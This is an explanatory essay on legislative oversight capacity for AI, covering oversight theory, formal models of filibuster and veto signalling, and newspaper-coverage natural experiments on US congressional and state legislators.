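# Can Legislatures Keep Their Capacity to Oversee AI as AI Changes Political Information?

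## What does a legislature need in order to oversee AI?

Legislative oversight is how an elected assembly finds out what the government and private companies are doing, and acts on what it learns. In the United States it goes back almost to the founding. After a coalition of American Indian tribes defeated a force under General Arthur St. Clair in November 1791, the House of Representatives set up a special committee, asked the general to testify and requested papers from President Washington's administration. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) treats this as Congress's first formal investigation.

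Artificial intelligence (AI) is a recent and unusual subject of legislative oversight. Legislators learn about the world largely from outsiders such as reporters, constituents, lobbyists and invited experts, and AI is changing what several of these groups send them. The fear is that worse information will weaken the oversight of AI, which will then let AI make the information even worse.

Most of the research concerns the US Congress, which has far more staff than most legislatures and faces a president it does not choose. Findings that depend on either fact may not hold for a parliament whose majority supports the government.

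### Oversight, capacity and gridlock

A joint committee of Congress defined oversight in 1993 as reviewing and supervising the executive and the way public policy is carried out. That definition doesn't mention companies, although the Congressional Research Service, which quotes it, adds that the same methods generally work for private firms. Selin and Moore (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, include inquiries into private industry in the definition and give AI as their example. They argue that even if a hearing on AI never questions a government official, it can still reveal a fault in government, which is that no agency can act because no statute allows it to. The broader definition is more useful for AI, so oversight here means finding out what companies and the executive are doing and acting on it, through hearings, demands for documents, budgets and laws.

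Legislatures can conduct oversight without holding hearings, though hearings are public and easy to count. Selin and Moore open with an example. In July 2019 the news organisation ProPublica revealed a secret Facebook group for about 9,500 current and former border agents, in which agents joked about the deaths of migrants. A House committee investigated without holding a hearing on the group. "Hearings aren't really about oversight, they're about politics," one former staffer told Selin and Moore. The committee's staff went through posts and emails, read reports by the department's inspector general and used material from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. More than two years later, they published a report showing that the border agency had known of the misconduct for years before the press did.

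Oversight capacity means the staff, expertise, time, legal powers and reliable information a legislature needs to oversee AI. In testimony to a House committee on modernising Congress, Kosar (2020) spoke more broadly of "the human and physical infrastructure Congress needs to resolve public problems", and treated people as central to it.

*Investigating the investigators* (Cohen, 2026) traces the court rulings that gave Congress most of its legal powers to investigate. In 1927 the Supreme Court presumed that a congressional inquiry serves lawmaking, and upheld the Senate's power to punish a witness who ignored a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. In 1957 it ruled that Congress may not expose private affairs without a clear legislative aim. In 2020 it set a more demanding test for subpoenas that seek a president's records. Since the 2020 test covers only presidents,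 an AI company would presumably have to challenge a subpoena under the older rules, and a committee that could name the law it was considering would have a fairly strong case.

Capacity is distinct from the political will to use it. Hall and Miler (2008) argue in *What Happens After the Alarm* that oversight takes individual legislators a lot of effort, and that voters rarely trace a better agency decision back to the member who pressed for it. So a committee can have enough staff and still do nothing, while a motivated committee can ask the wrong questions because neither its members nor its staff know the right ones.

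Gridlock is failure to act on issues that are on the political agenda. The definition has to mention the agenda because a legislature that passes few laws may simply have had little to do. Brookings, a Washington research institute, describes the political scientist Sarah Binder's measure of gridlock in *3 charts that capture the rise in congressional gridlock*. Binder lists the issues that unsigned *New York Times* editorials discussed during a Congress, whichever side the paper took, and calculates the percentage on which Congress and the president had not acted by the end of that Congress.

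A gridlocked Congress can still oversee the executive, because a law needs both chambers and usually the president's signature, while a committee can open an inquiry alone. Divided government, in which one party holds the presidency and the other controls a chamber of Congress, can reduce lawmaking while increasing oversight. Brookings' *Going Nowhere* (2000) estimates that gridlock was about 8 percent higher under divided government between 1951 and 1996. *How Are Politicians Informed*, by Ban, Park and You, cites research by Kriner and Schickler that strongly links divided government to investigative hearings on the executive. Menashi's *Congressional Incentives and the Administrative State* argues that Congress has structural reasons to do oversight at the expense of lawmaking. A majority that likes the president, however, can pass many laws and still do little oversight.

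The two sometimes meet. In 2020 four senators from both parties investigated the contractor that had run the national organ-transplant network for decades, Cohen reports, and a 2023 law included many of their recommendations.

### How legislators find things out

*How Congress Gathers Information* (Ban, Park and You, 2025) points out that members of Congress are not experts in most of the fields they legislate on. They therefore rely on the press, constituents, witnesses, lobbyists, their personal and committee staff, and Congress's nonpartisan, expert support agencies for information.

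Reporters work quickly and look in places where no legislator has thought to look, but their coverage follows public interest. Drawing on OECD work, *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) treats media reports of AI incidents as an early warning but an incomplete measure of harm, because attention varies widely between topics and over time. For example, a rise in stories about faked videos may reflect an increase in faked videos or greater interest from editors.

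When constituents write, call or ask for help with an agency, legislators learn how a policy is working in their district. Constituents are less likely to know why a policy fails. Ban and colleagues counted words associated with analysis in testimony to House committees. Officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, while religious groups and citizens without an organisation used the lowest. The gap between officials and ordinary citizens was modest, at about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923, and counting keywords is a crude measure. A more basic weakness is that legislators have to infer the opinion of a whole district from the people who write in, and assume that those people are real.

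Witnesses at hearings answer questions in public, and members of both parties can press them. Ban and colleagues compiled data on 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. About a quarter were executive branch officials, about 15 percent came from corporations and trade associations, and 8 percent came from think tanks and universities. The committee chair has the final say over most of the witness list, so the list can reflect what the chair wants people to hear.

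*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The technology industry supplied the largest group of witnesses, and senators often repeated the industry's claims without the caveats. For example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told them that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not. At a later hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". The study is small and openly critical of the industry. It provides decent evidence that senators picked up the industry's language, but much weaker evidence about how that affected legislation.

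Lobbyists give legislators labour as well as detailed knowledge. Hall and Miler surveyed lobbyists who had fought over new federal air-quality rules in 1997. They found that lobbying worked as a kind of subsidy, in which lobbyists gave information and staff work to legislators who already agreed with them, and those legislators then intervened more. Environmental and health groups did this successfully, but private interests had an advantage that their campaign contributions did not explain. The study covers only one dispute, but it suggests that fewer legislators will be equipped to pursue a concern that has no organised backers.

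A legislature needs staff and support agencies that can judge the quality of everything else it relies on for oversight. These can have too few people or too little expertise. In an older survey of senior congressional staff, 83 percent called adequate staff skills very important, but 15 percent were very satisfied with them, as Good Authority reported in *Congress just doesn't know enough to do its job well. Here's why*. LaPira, Drutman and Kosar, editors of the essay collection *Congress Overwhelmed* (2020), argue that thin staffing leaves legislators at the mercy of lobbyists and the bureaucracy.

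Outside experts may not fill the gap, as a natural experiment suggests (a study that uses an accident of timing or geography in place of random assignment). In 1995 a new House majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science and technology since the 1970s. Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had requested the most reports from the office with the other committees. After the closure, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities at those two committees fell by at least 24 percent. The evidence is limited because only two committees were heavy users, and the same majority also cut committee staff across the House. The likely explanation for the drop is that committees need someone who knows which scientist to call.

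### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, drew the distinction that most later work on oversight uses. In police-patrol oversight, the legislature routinely looks for problems itself. It "examines a sample of executive-agency activities" to catch violations and discourage new ones. The Congressional Research Service gives annual budget hearings as an example.

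In fire-alarm oversight, the legislature waits for outsiders to raise a complaint. Under McCubbins and Schwartz's definition, Congress first "establishes a system of rules, procedures, and informal practices" that lets citizens and interest groups examine decisions, bring charges and seek remedies. The Congressional Research Service gives an example from 2014, when news outlets and an inspector general reported long waits at veterans' hospitals and the deaths of patients on the waiting lists. Congress investigated and then passed legislation.

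Alarms take little effort from the legislature because others do the monitoring. They may also deter misconduct if officials expect a complaint. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) collects the ways they go wrong. It focuses mainly on voters watching politicians, but it draws on studies of agencies and courts, and the same logic applies to legislative oversight.

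Some watchers report only one kind of error. Students complain to the professor about a grade that is too low but never about one that is too high, and an agency's clients likewise report refusals but not undeserved favours. Other watchers raise so many false alarms that the overseer stops listening. If nobody can easily check a complaint, the accused can call it fake, and the overseer may disregard it even when it is true. Cameron and Gordon therefore stress trusted media and investigative journalism.

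A legislature that relies on alarms is vulnerable to any change in the quality of the information outsiders bring it. If AI floods its offices with complaints, staff have more reason to ignore them all. If convincing forgeries become common, genuine documents become weaker evidence. Seifter (2018) finds that US state agencies are less transparent than federal ones and have fewer watchdog groups and reporters following them, so a state legislature may hear no alarm only because no one was watching. A legislature that also patrols, by inspecting for itself, can compare the complaints with its own findings. Patrols still depend on honest records, which is a problem when the company being inspected writes them.

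### Why AI is hard to oversee

The company that built an AI model holds much of what a legislature would want to know about it, including the training data, internal test results, and incidents that were never made public. Outsiders usually cannot examine an unreleased model unless its developer lets them, whereas they can measure soot in the air without a factory's permission. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers from many countries agree, calls on policymakers to set up "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. This is close to what McCubbins and Schwartz meant by a system of rules, without which outsiders would have little evidence to raise an alarm.

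A legislature also needs speed. The inquiry into the border agents' Facebook group took over two years, and an AI company may replace its main model several times in that period. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both the information gap and the pace of development as challenges for policymakers. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments must either act early on limited evidence or wait for better evidence and risk acting too late.

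Few legislative staff are trained to close the gap themselves. In written testimony to House appropriators, Rackey (2026) asked for more money for committees to hire subject experts and noted that committees now hold fewer hearings and call fewer witnesses.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a long-standing "capability-accountability trap", in which governments need experts to manage complicated technology, but courts, legislators and the public then struggle to follow the experts' decisions. Justice John Paul Stevens of the Supreme Court once admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Much of the expertise in AI belongs to companies, so legislators who don't understand an issue may defer to them. Legislators also need to oversee the executive, since federal agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI.

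Caputo thinks AI could also loosen the trap by explaining technical material in plain terms and letting overseers query large records at low cost. If that is right, AI both adds to and reduces oversight capacity, and an assessment based only on the losses will be too pessimistic.

### The four links of the feared loop

The feedback loop consists of four claims. They need different kinds of evidence, and support for one is not support for the next.

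1. AI changes political information. Experiments can show what AI-written text does to people who read it. They cannot show how much of it people meet in ordinary life, so this link also needs counts from real campaigns, newsrooms and legislators' inboxes, and some idea of what people would have read otherwise.

2. Changed information weakens the incentive or the ability of legislators to act. Incentive falls if voters no longer notice neglect; ability falls if legislators cannot tell a real complaint from a manufactured one. The best evidence would come from natural experiments, for instance a newspaper that closes for reasons unrelated to local politics. Applying older cases to AI means assuming that its effects resemble the loss of a newspaper, which is a large assumption.

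3. Oversight of AI suffers. This takes a record of what legislatures have done about AI (inquiries opened, documents obtained, laws passed) and a reason to blame bad information for the gaps. Lobbying, party interest and honest disagreement about regulation could all produce the same gaps. The senators in Leach's study leaned on industry witnesses whom they had invited themselves, and no flood of AI-written messages is needed to explain that.

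4. Unchecked AI changes political information further. Here the evidence has to show that oversight would have made a difference, perhaps by comparing places that regulate AI-made political content with similar places that do not. If information gets worse at the same rate in both, the circle is broken at this point, however weak the oversight.

Even if all four links hold, the loop will not necessarily escalate, because a small effect at each link would fade after one or two cycles.

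## How could poorly informed voters cause gridlock?

In the feared loop's second link, voters might stop noticing neglect, but the minority party might also have more reason to block bills. Stone (2013) argues in *Media and gridlock* that blocking bills becomes a more effective political signal for the minority party when the media inform voters less. A change in the media could then cause gridlock even if the parties' policies had moved no further apart.

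The theory applies only where a minority can block bills. In the US Senate, debate on a bill can continue until three-fifths of senators vote to end it (cloture), so 41 of the 100 senators can usually stop a bill by filibuster. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and South Korea have similar rules of varying strength, according to Kishishita (2016), in *An Informational Role of Supermajority Rules in Monitoring the Majority Party’s Activities*. Kasamatsu and Kishishita (2024), in *Does Informative Opposition Influence Electoral Accountability?*, modelled an opposition that can only vote no, and found that a no vote may tell voters something but doesn't change how they vote. An opposition's power to delay a bill does affect how they vote.

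### How Stone's model works

Stone's abstract gives the main result, and Kishishita describes the types of party and what they lose by blocking. The order of moves and the voters' reasoning below are reconstructed from those two accounts.

1. The majority party proposes a bill, and the minority party decides whether to block the vote. A party may be idealistic, meaning that it wants what is best for a typical voter, or partisan, meaning that it wants what is best for itself. Voters don't know which.

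2. Voters see that the minority blocked the bill, but only some of them learn from the media whether the bill was good. Stone represents the media by a single number that sets how well informed voters are, and doesn't model what reporters choose to cover.

3. An idealistic minority blocks only bad bills. A voter who knows nothing else about a blocked bill therefore has some reason to think it was bad, and to think less of the majority that proposed it.

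4. A partisan minority can take advantage of this by blocking a good bill. Uninformed voters can't tell the difference. Informed voters can, and they conclude that the minority is partisan, which damages its reputation.

5. The partisan minority weighs the gain among uninformed voters against the loss among informed ones. As the informed share falls, the gain grows and the loss shrinks, so the minority blocks more good bills.

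The third step is reasonable even for voters who are quite cynical. Suppose that half of all bills are good, and that half of minority parties are idealistic and block only bad bills, while the rest are partisan and block everything. Out of 100 bills, minorities will block all 50 bad ones and 25 of the good ones. Two-thirds of blocked bills are then bad, so a voter who knows only that a bill was blocked should raise their estimate of the chance that it is bad from one-half to two-thirds.

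### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not Stone's. Suppose a minority party that blocks a good bill gains 1 unit of support for each uninformed voter and loses 2 for each informed voter. If 40 percent of voters are informed, the party gains 0.6 and loses 0.8 per voter on average, a net loss of 0.2, so it lets the bill through. If 30 percent are informed, it gains 0.7 and loses 0.6, a net gain of 0.1, so it blocks the bill, although neither the bill nor the party's opinion of it has changed.

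If a share *p* of voters is informed, the net result of blocking is (1 − *p*) − 2*p*, or 1 − 3*p*, so blocking brings a net gain whenever fewer than a third of voters are informed. A fall from 60 to 50 percent would therefore not make blocking worthwhile. The damage from a decline in the news depends on where the decline starts, and nobody knows the real break-even point.

The minority gains 1 unit per uninformed voter only because those voters treat blocking as a sign that the bill is bad. If partisan minorities always block good bills, voters learn that blocking is weak evidence against a bill, and the gain shrinks. The last column below gives the smallest gain per uninformed voter at which the minority still breaks even.

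| Informed voters | Net result of blocking, per voter, at a gain of 1 | Gain needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.2 | 1.33 |
| 30% | +0.1 | 0.86 |
| 20% | +0.4 | 0.50 |
| 10% | +0.7 | 0.22 |

At 30 percent, even a small loss of credibility means the minority no longer benefits from blocking, so it would probably block some good bills and let others pass. At 10 percent, it can block good bills much more often before voters' distrust removes the benefit.

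Distrust could also undermine the mechanism from the start. If voters in the 100-bill example thought that only one minority party in ten was idealistic, they would put the chance that a blocked bill was bad at only about 53 percent. Stone's theory depends on voters who know little about bills but still have some faith in the opposition's motives. That may describe the opposition's own supporters better than a whole electorate in which people assume the other side has bad motives.

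Stone reports that the model's other predictions are consistent with recent trends in US politics, but this is fairly weak support because several other theories are also consistent with rising obstruction.

### Obstruction as an honest warning

Blocking a vote can also help voters. In Kishishita's model, everyone knows that both parties are self-interested. The parties know which of two policies is better for a typical voter, but the voter doesn't, so a majority that prefers the worse policy is tempted to present it as the better one. If the minority blocks the vote, the existing policy stays in place. News outlets then decide whether to pay for an investigation, which only sometimes uncovers the truth, and an election follows.

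Under certain conditions, the minority blocks a bill only when the bill is bad for the voter, because a minority that blocks a good bill risks being found out by reporters and losing the election. Without reporters, the minority would gain equally from blocking good and bad bills, so voters could learn nothing from the blocking. Blocking also helps reporters decide which bills to investigate, so it works as a kind of fire alarm set off by the opposition party. The majority can't escape by pressing news outlets to stay silent, since voters already suspect the blocked bill.

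Having some voters who are already well informed isn't enough to make blocking a bill a credible warning that the bill is bad. In an earlier draft, Kishishita considers voters who can sometimes recognise a good policy by themselves, without reporters. The minority then gets the same net benefit from blocking a good bill as a bad one, because voters would have turned against some bad bills without any warning. The investigation that follows the warning makes it credible. In Stone's model, however, informed voters are enough, because a party has a reputation for idealism to lose.

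For its objection to be credible to voters, the minority must also sacrifice something when it blocks a bill. A party that wants radical reform does so when it blocks a gradual reform and keeps the old policy, but a party that likes the old policy gives up nothing. By this reasoning, if a party opposes all regulation of AI, its filibuster of an AI bill is poor evidence that the bill is bad.

Kishishita cites two findings as support. Mixon, Gibson and Upadhyaya (2003) reported that introducing legislative television increased the number of filibusters, and Curry (2015) found that people were less likely to approve of a bill after seeing a filibuster. Both findings suggest that filibusters send voters a message, but neither shows whether the message is true, so the findings fit Stone's model just as well.

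The model is harder to reconcile with how often senators obstruct. When the warning works as Kishishita describes, the majority expects exposure and proposes only good policies, so the minority never has to block anything. Frequent filibusters mean some condition of the model fails in practice. One doubtful assumption is that news outlets can withhold the truth but can't report falsehoods.

### Vetoes meant for an audience

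Voters may be uninformed about politicians as well as about bills. *The politics of blame* (Groseclose and McCarty, 2001) models a Congress that knows how extreme the president is and a public that doesn't. Congress wants the president to look extreme, and the president wants to look moderate. Congress therefore sometimes writes a bill that it knows the president will veto, even when another bill would have left both of them better off.

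Cameron and McCarty (2004) set out a simple version in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*. Voters judge a president by the expected distance between the president's views and their own. To take made-up numbers, suppose a moderate president would be 1 step away and an extreme one 5, and voters think there is a 25 percent chance that the president is extreme. The expected distance is then 2. Congress offers a moderate president an acceptable bill and an extreme president an unacceptable one, so voters who see a veto conclude that the president is extreme, and the expected distance rises to 5.

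If voters had already known this, they would have learned nothing from the veto, and Congress would have done better to write a bill that could become law. Cameron and McCarty conclude that voters' uncertainty is necessary for vetoes of this kind. The model also predicts more such vetoes in election years and when the public thinks the president's views are close to its own. Groseclose and McCarty tested the prediction that a president's approval falls after a veto and found support for it.

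The party that blocks the bill gains support in Stone's model and loses it in this one. In both, one side benefits from the bill's failure because voters are poorly informed, but which side benefits depends on what those voters already believe. A voter who thinks the president is a moderate may be shocked by a veto, while one who distrusts Congress may take the same veto as evidence that the bill was bad.

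### Blocking the other party because it is the other party

Broockman and Butler argue in *Partisan Obstruction in Antimajoritarian Institutions* that politicians sometimes block a policy merely because the other party proposed it. They give an example from 2010, when Republican senators John McCain and Mitch McConnell helped defeat a deficit task force that they had recommended. Journalists reported that the senators didn't want President Obama, who had since embraced the idea, to get credit for it.

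Broockman and Butler expect parties to act this way on prominent issues because a popular success helps the other side win elections and pass more of its programme. On minor issues, legislators don't have time to study every proposal, so they judge proposals by the proposer's party. Only the first reason depends on what voters think, while the second is a problem of oversight capacity because it comes from legislators' own lack of information.

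Broockman and Butler tested both ideas on US mayors and city councillors in a 2012 survey. In one experiment, 621 officials read about a plan to replace part of a city's sales tax with a petrol tax, or the reverse. On average, they gave the plan a 39 percent chance of being right for the city when it came from their own party, and a 26 percent chance when it came from the other party. Reversing the plan moved their answers by about 12 points, so the party label mattered roughly as much as the policy. Broockman and Butler expect that the gap would be much smaller if officials studied the plan closely and heard from experts.

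In the second experiment, about 290 officials read that a new mayor had taken up a popular tax plan which councillors from the other party had once supported. Some read that the councillors let it pass, and others that they blocked it. Officials who read that the plan was blocked rated the mayor's expected popularity 6.6 points lower on a 100-point scale. They also rated the blockers 6.6 points more likely to face a difficult primary, the election in which a party chooses its candidate. Blocking made no clear difference to the mayor's expected chances of re-election. The popularity result should be read with some caution, because one group judged whether the mayor would become more popular after a success and the other whether the mayor would become less popular after a failure. City councils are also very different from the Senate. But the participants were working politicians, and they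 apparently thought that blocking a popular policy had both a benefit and a drawback.

Primary voters can also reward obstruction, but only if they are paying attention. *The Reputation Politics of the Filibuster* models a party whose core primary voters watch the bargaining. By taking on the burden of a filibuster, the party convinces them that it cares about an issue. LegBranch's *How filibustering and strategic parties contribute to gridlock* gives an example from the late 1990s, when Senate Democrats repeatedly filibustered to bring up campaign finance reform, which raised the issue's profile.

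### Gridlock from preferences and voting rules alone

Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* explains gridlock by what legislators want and how many votes the rules require, so signals may have nothing to do with it. The decisive legislator is the one whose vote ends a filibuster or overrides a veto. In this theory, the media have no role and divided government has little effect.

Suppose 100 senators are numbered 1 to 100 from left to right, and each wants the policy at their own number. If the existing policy is at 20, a bill that moves it to 50 brings it closer to what 65 senators want, and ending a filibuster takes only 60 votes. If the existing policy is at 45, the same bill attracts only 53 senators, so it fails despite majority support, even if every voter understands it perfectly. Krehbiel's followers call the range of policies that are stuck in this way the gridlock interval. A president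 with a veto can widen it, because an override takes two-thirds of each chamber.

The US minimum wage is a real example of gridlock. *Revolving Gridlock* (Brady and Volden, 1998) describes how, after the 1980 election, the Senate had enough liberals to filibuster a cut but too few to override President Reagan's certain veto of an increase. The wage was $3.35 an hour in 1981, and inflation eroded its value through the decade.

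The main prediction of Krehbiel's broader theory is that a wider gridlock interval means fewer laws. Gray and Jenkins (2017), in *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws*, note that earlier studies had not found strong support for this. They separated laws on which liberals and conservatives disagree in principle from other laws. The prediction then held for the first group, but in the second a wider interval went with more laws. This is decent evidence for the theory, though it would be stronger if the prediction had held without sorting the laws this way. Much of AI policy may fall outside the theory's scope, since it isn't obvious that liberals and conservatives disagree in principle about, for example, a rule on reporting AI incidents.

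The theories of obstruction may all explain the smaller part of gridlock. The Center for Effective Government, at the University of Chicago, concludes that Senate majorities most often fail to pass their agendas because their own members disagree, and that the filibuster isn't the most important source of gridlock. Counting failed bills or party-line votes also can't show which theory is right because, as Broockman and Butler point out, two parties with different preferences would produce much the same voting record as two parties that block each other out of rivalry.

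Political information could still affect Krehbiel's kind of gridlock by changing who gets elected. In *From gridlock to polarization*, Jacob, Lee and Gratton ran an online experiment that varied how gridlocked participants believed an issue was. Moderates who thought it was more gridlocked became more willing to vote for an extreme candidate from their own party, probably because they didn't expect the candidate's proposals to pass. If enough voters reason this way, gridlock could lead to a divided legislature, which would cause more gridlock.

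### What the news tells people about blocked votes

Stone's signal works only if voters learn that the minority blocked a bill and think worse of the bill as a result. Meinke (2024) tested both parts in *Media Coverage of the Senate Filibuster and Its Effect on Public Opinion*, first by examining two decades of news coverage of failed cloture votes. Reports typically described these votes in general terms that hid the minority's role, or as if the bill had simply lost. Such coverage was more common on television, and became more common as 60 votes became the normal requirement in the Senate.

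Many voters, then, may never receive the signal. That is a problem for Stone's model, but it doesn't necessarily make obstruction less useful. Someone who hears only that a bill failed may blame the majority without judging whether the bill was good, so the minority would still gain from voters' ignorance, though in a simpler way than Stone describes.

Meinke then ran a survey experiment on the effects of different reports. He found limited evidence that people who read more detail about the cloture vote became less supportive of the policy. They also thought the Senate's procedure was less fair. The drop in support fits the idea that people treat obstruction as a bad sign about a bill. However, support dropped among people who identified with the minority party, while those who identified with the majority party became less approving of the process. The typical voter in Stone's model could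 be won over, but the signal in Meinke's experiment seems to have influenced mainly people who already sided with the minority party, so it would win that party few new votes.

Meinke's experiment did not directly test Stone's model, because the two involve different kinds of information. In Stone's model, better information weakens obstruction because voters learn that the blocked bill was good. In Meinke's experiment, people learned more about how the minority had blocked the bill, which if anything made obstruction more effective. The growth in filibusters after the arrival of television is consistent with that result. A direct test of Stone's model would have to tell everyone that the minority had blocked a bill and vary what they know about its quality.

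Other research on public reactions is consistent with a large role for reporters. LSE's *People can prefer a policy win for the party they oppose* describes an experiment in which people viewed gridlock on energy policy more favorably when they read that it came from ideological disagreement rather than partisan fighting. So how much the public objects to obstruction depends partly on how the news explains it.

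Voters may also know more than these models assume. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), the political scientists Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien report that news coverage gives the public a good signal of which way national policy is heading, and that the best-informed people aren't the only ones who respond to it. But a voter can know that spending is rising without knowing who stopped a particular bill, or whether it deserved to pass.

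### If AI changes what voters know

None of these researchers studied AI, but their theories lead to different predictions about its effects. Suppose AI leaves fewer voters able to tell whether a bill is good, perhaps because they read short automated summaries instead of a reporter's account. Stone's model predicts that minorities will then block more good bills, including bills on AI. Blocking would increase most where the share of informed voters was already close to the break-even point.

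Kishishita's model predicts a different harm. If news outlets can no longer afford to investigate, or if convincing forgeries make their findings easy to dismiss, a blocked vote stops being a credible warning, and a self-interested majority can pass bad bills with less fear of exposure. The legislature might look productive while its laws got worse. Groseclose and McCarty's model implies more staged vetoes if voters become less certain what a president stands for. Krehbiel's model implies no change unless voters elect different people.

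AI could also leave voters better informed, for instance by explaining long bills in plain language. In Stone's model, a party then loses more by blocking a good bill. The benefit would be smaller if people mostly used AI to follow the political fight. Learning that a party had filibustered might turn its supporters against the bill, as in Meinke's experiment, and attentive primary voters might reward the party for filibustering. Broockman and Butler's argument also suggests that the more voters would reward a mayor or president for a good policy, the more the other party gains by stopping it. Voters would need to know both that the bill was good and who had blocked it.

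Even if Stone is right, the effect on AI oversight would be uneven. Committees could still open inquiries, but the Senate will usually need 60 votes to pass a law that makes AI companies report their failures.

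## Have past changes in the news media weakened legislatures?

Stone's model of obstruction implies that poorly informed voters make legislatures work worse. If so, legislators should behave differently when news coverage of them changes. Several natural experiments suggest that they generally do, and that members of US legislatures who get less local coverage do somewhat less for their districts and vote more often with their party. There is much less evidence that the legislature as a whole then passes fewer laws or oversees anyone less closely.

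To measure how news coverage affects legislators, researchers need coverage that varies for reasons unrelated to the legislators or their voters, such as where a newspaper's delivery area happens to end. Comparing legislators who get a lot of coverage with those who get little doesn't isolate the effect. A newspaper may write more about a member who works hard, and people who follow politics will both buy more news and watch their representative more closely.

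### Newspapers that don't fit their districts

In *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, Snyder and Strömberg (2008) used the mismatch between newspaper markets and congressional districts. Newspapers sell mainly around their home city, while district boundaries depend on population counts, court rulings and party interests. A newspaper whose readers nearly all live in one district has good reason to report on that district's House member, but one whose readers are spread across ten districts will probably cover each member thinly.

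Snyder and Strömberg measure the fit with a number between 0 and 1, which they call congruence. For each newspaper sold in a district, they take the share of its readers who live there, then average these shares, giving more weight to the papers that sell most in the district.

Suppose two newspapers, the Herald and the Courier, each sell 100,000 copies across two districts, East and West. If the Herald sells only in East and the Courier only in West, congruence is 1 in both districts. If each paper sells half its copies in each district, congruence is 0.5. Now suppose the Herald sells 80,000 copies in East and 20,000 in West, and the Courier does the reverse. The Herald then has 80 percent of newspaper sales in East, and 80 percent of its own sales are there. For the Courier, both figures are 20 percent. Congruence in East is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. People buy the same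 number of newspapers in all three cases, but the papers have more reason to write about their readers' own representatives when congruence is higher.

Real districts vary about as much as these invented ones. The main paper in the north of one Missouri district was the *St. Joseph News-Press*, which had 93 percent of its readers in the district. People in the south read the *Kansas City Star*, which had only 18 percent of its readers in the district.

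Snyder and Strömberg counted articles in 161 newspapers between 1991 and 2002 to check that congruence affects coverage. A typical paper mentioned a representative in about 100 articles a year, and a paper with all its readers in the district would print about 50 more such articles than one with almost none. Voters in congruent areas were also better at naming a House candidate. Going from the lowest to the highest congruence made about as much difference as going from a grade-school education to some college.

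Snyder and Strömberg provide strong evidence that newspapers, rather than differences in readers' interest in politics, explain why voters in congruent areas knew more about their representatives. If people there were simply more interested in politics, they should also have been better at naming a senator or saying which party controlled the House, but they were not. The effect on voters' knowledge also held when Snyder and Strömberg looked only at changes in congruence caused by new district boundaries, which in 1992 increased congruence in 1,376 counties and reduced it in 1,532.

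### What well-covered members of Congress do

Snyder and Strömberg then looked at how representatives behaved between 1982 and 2004. Members testified at congressional hearings an average of 3.8 times per two-year Congress. Going from a congruence of 0 to 1 raised this by 46 percent, or about 1.5 appearances. It also narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' voting records by about 25 percent and raised federal spending per person by about 10 percent. The 2010 journal version keeps the main findings.

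But few districts are near 0 or 1. The standard deviation, a measure of how much districts typically differ, was 0.24, so the realistic effects are about a quarter as large: roughly one extra appearance every three Congresses, a voting gap 6 percent smaller, and 2 or 3 percent more federal money. The spending result is the least certain. When Snyder and Strömberg relied only on changes in district boundaries, the estimate for the full range from 0 to 1 fell to between 3 and 5 percent and was only weakly significant. They think this is because earlier decisions determine much of what the government spends in a given year.

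Snyder and Strömberg counted how often representatives appeared as witnesses at hearings, not how often they questioned witnesses, so this result is less about oversight than it may sound. Their example is Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat from a highly congruent district, who testified 14 times in 1994. Eight of those times were before the Appropriations Committee, and at one he asked it to fund public works such as port projects in his district. This is hard work for constituents, but it isn't an attempt to find out what the government or a company is doing.

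Brooks's case also shows how news coverage can hurt politicians who are loyal to their party. The *Houston Chronicle* reported at length on his support for a crime bill that banned assault weapons, a position more popular with his party's leaders than with his voters. He lost his seat that November, partly because of the bill.

Snyder and Strömberg found mixed results on committee assignments. Members from congruent districts seemed more likely to sit on committees that distribute benefits to constituencies, such as Agriculture, but the relationship disappeared once they controlled for the kind of district. They found more consistent signs that these members were less likely to sit on the House Judiciary and foreign affairs committees, which deal with broad national policy. If that is right, local coverage may draw members away from some of the committees that a legislature would use to oversee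 a national industry. A decline in local news would then reduce service to constituents without necessarily reducing such oversight.

Effects found in single districts also may not carry over to Congress as a whole. A well-covered member may win money for the district at the expense of districts whose members no newspaper covers. If every district lost its newspaper, no member would be at a disadvantage, and total spending might not change. This objection applies less to the voting result, because one member can become more moderate without another becoming more extreme.

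### State legislatures, where fewer people are watching

In *Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures*, Myers (2025) applied the same method to the 49 states with partisan legislatures (Nebraska's is officially nonpartisan) from 2000 to 2022. Only 10 percent of people in a 2018 survey could name their state legislator, so an extra newspaper article might matter a great deal or go unnoticed.

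Myers searched 272 newspapers and found nearly a million articles about state legislators. Papers again wrote more about a member when more of their readers lived in the member's district. Milwaukee's main newspaper, for instance, had 81 percent of the city's market, but only 6 percent of its readers lived there because it sold across Wisconsin. Madison's main paper had the same share of its own city's market, but 24 percent of its readers lived there, so congruence was higher in Madison.

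The table gives the effects of raising congruence by one standard deviation, which was 0.19 in this study.

| Outcome | Change | Relative to the usual level |
|---|---|---|
| Floor votes missed | 0.3 percentage points fewer | 8% lower |
| Bills sponsored | about 2 more | 7% higher |
| Chance of a seat on a powerful committee | 1 percentage point higher | 3% higher |
| Voting gap between Democrats and Republicans who narrowly won | smaller | about 5% smaller |

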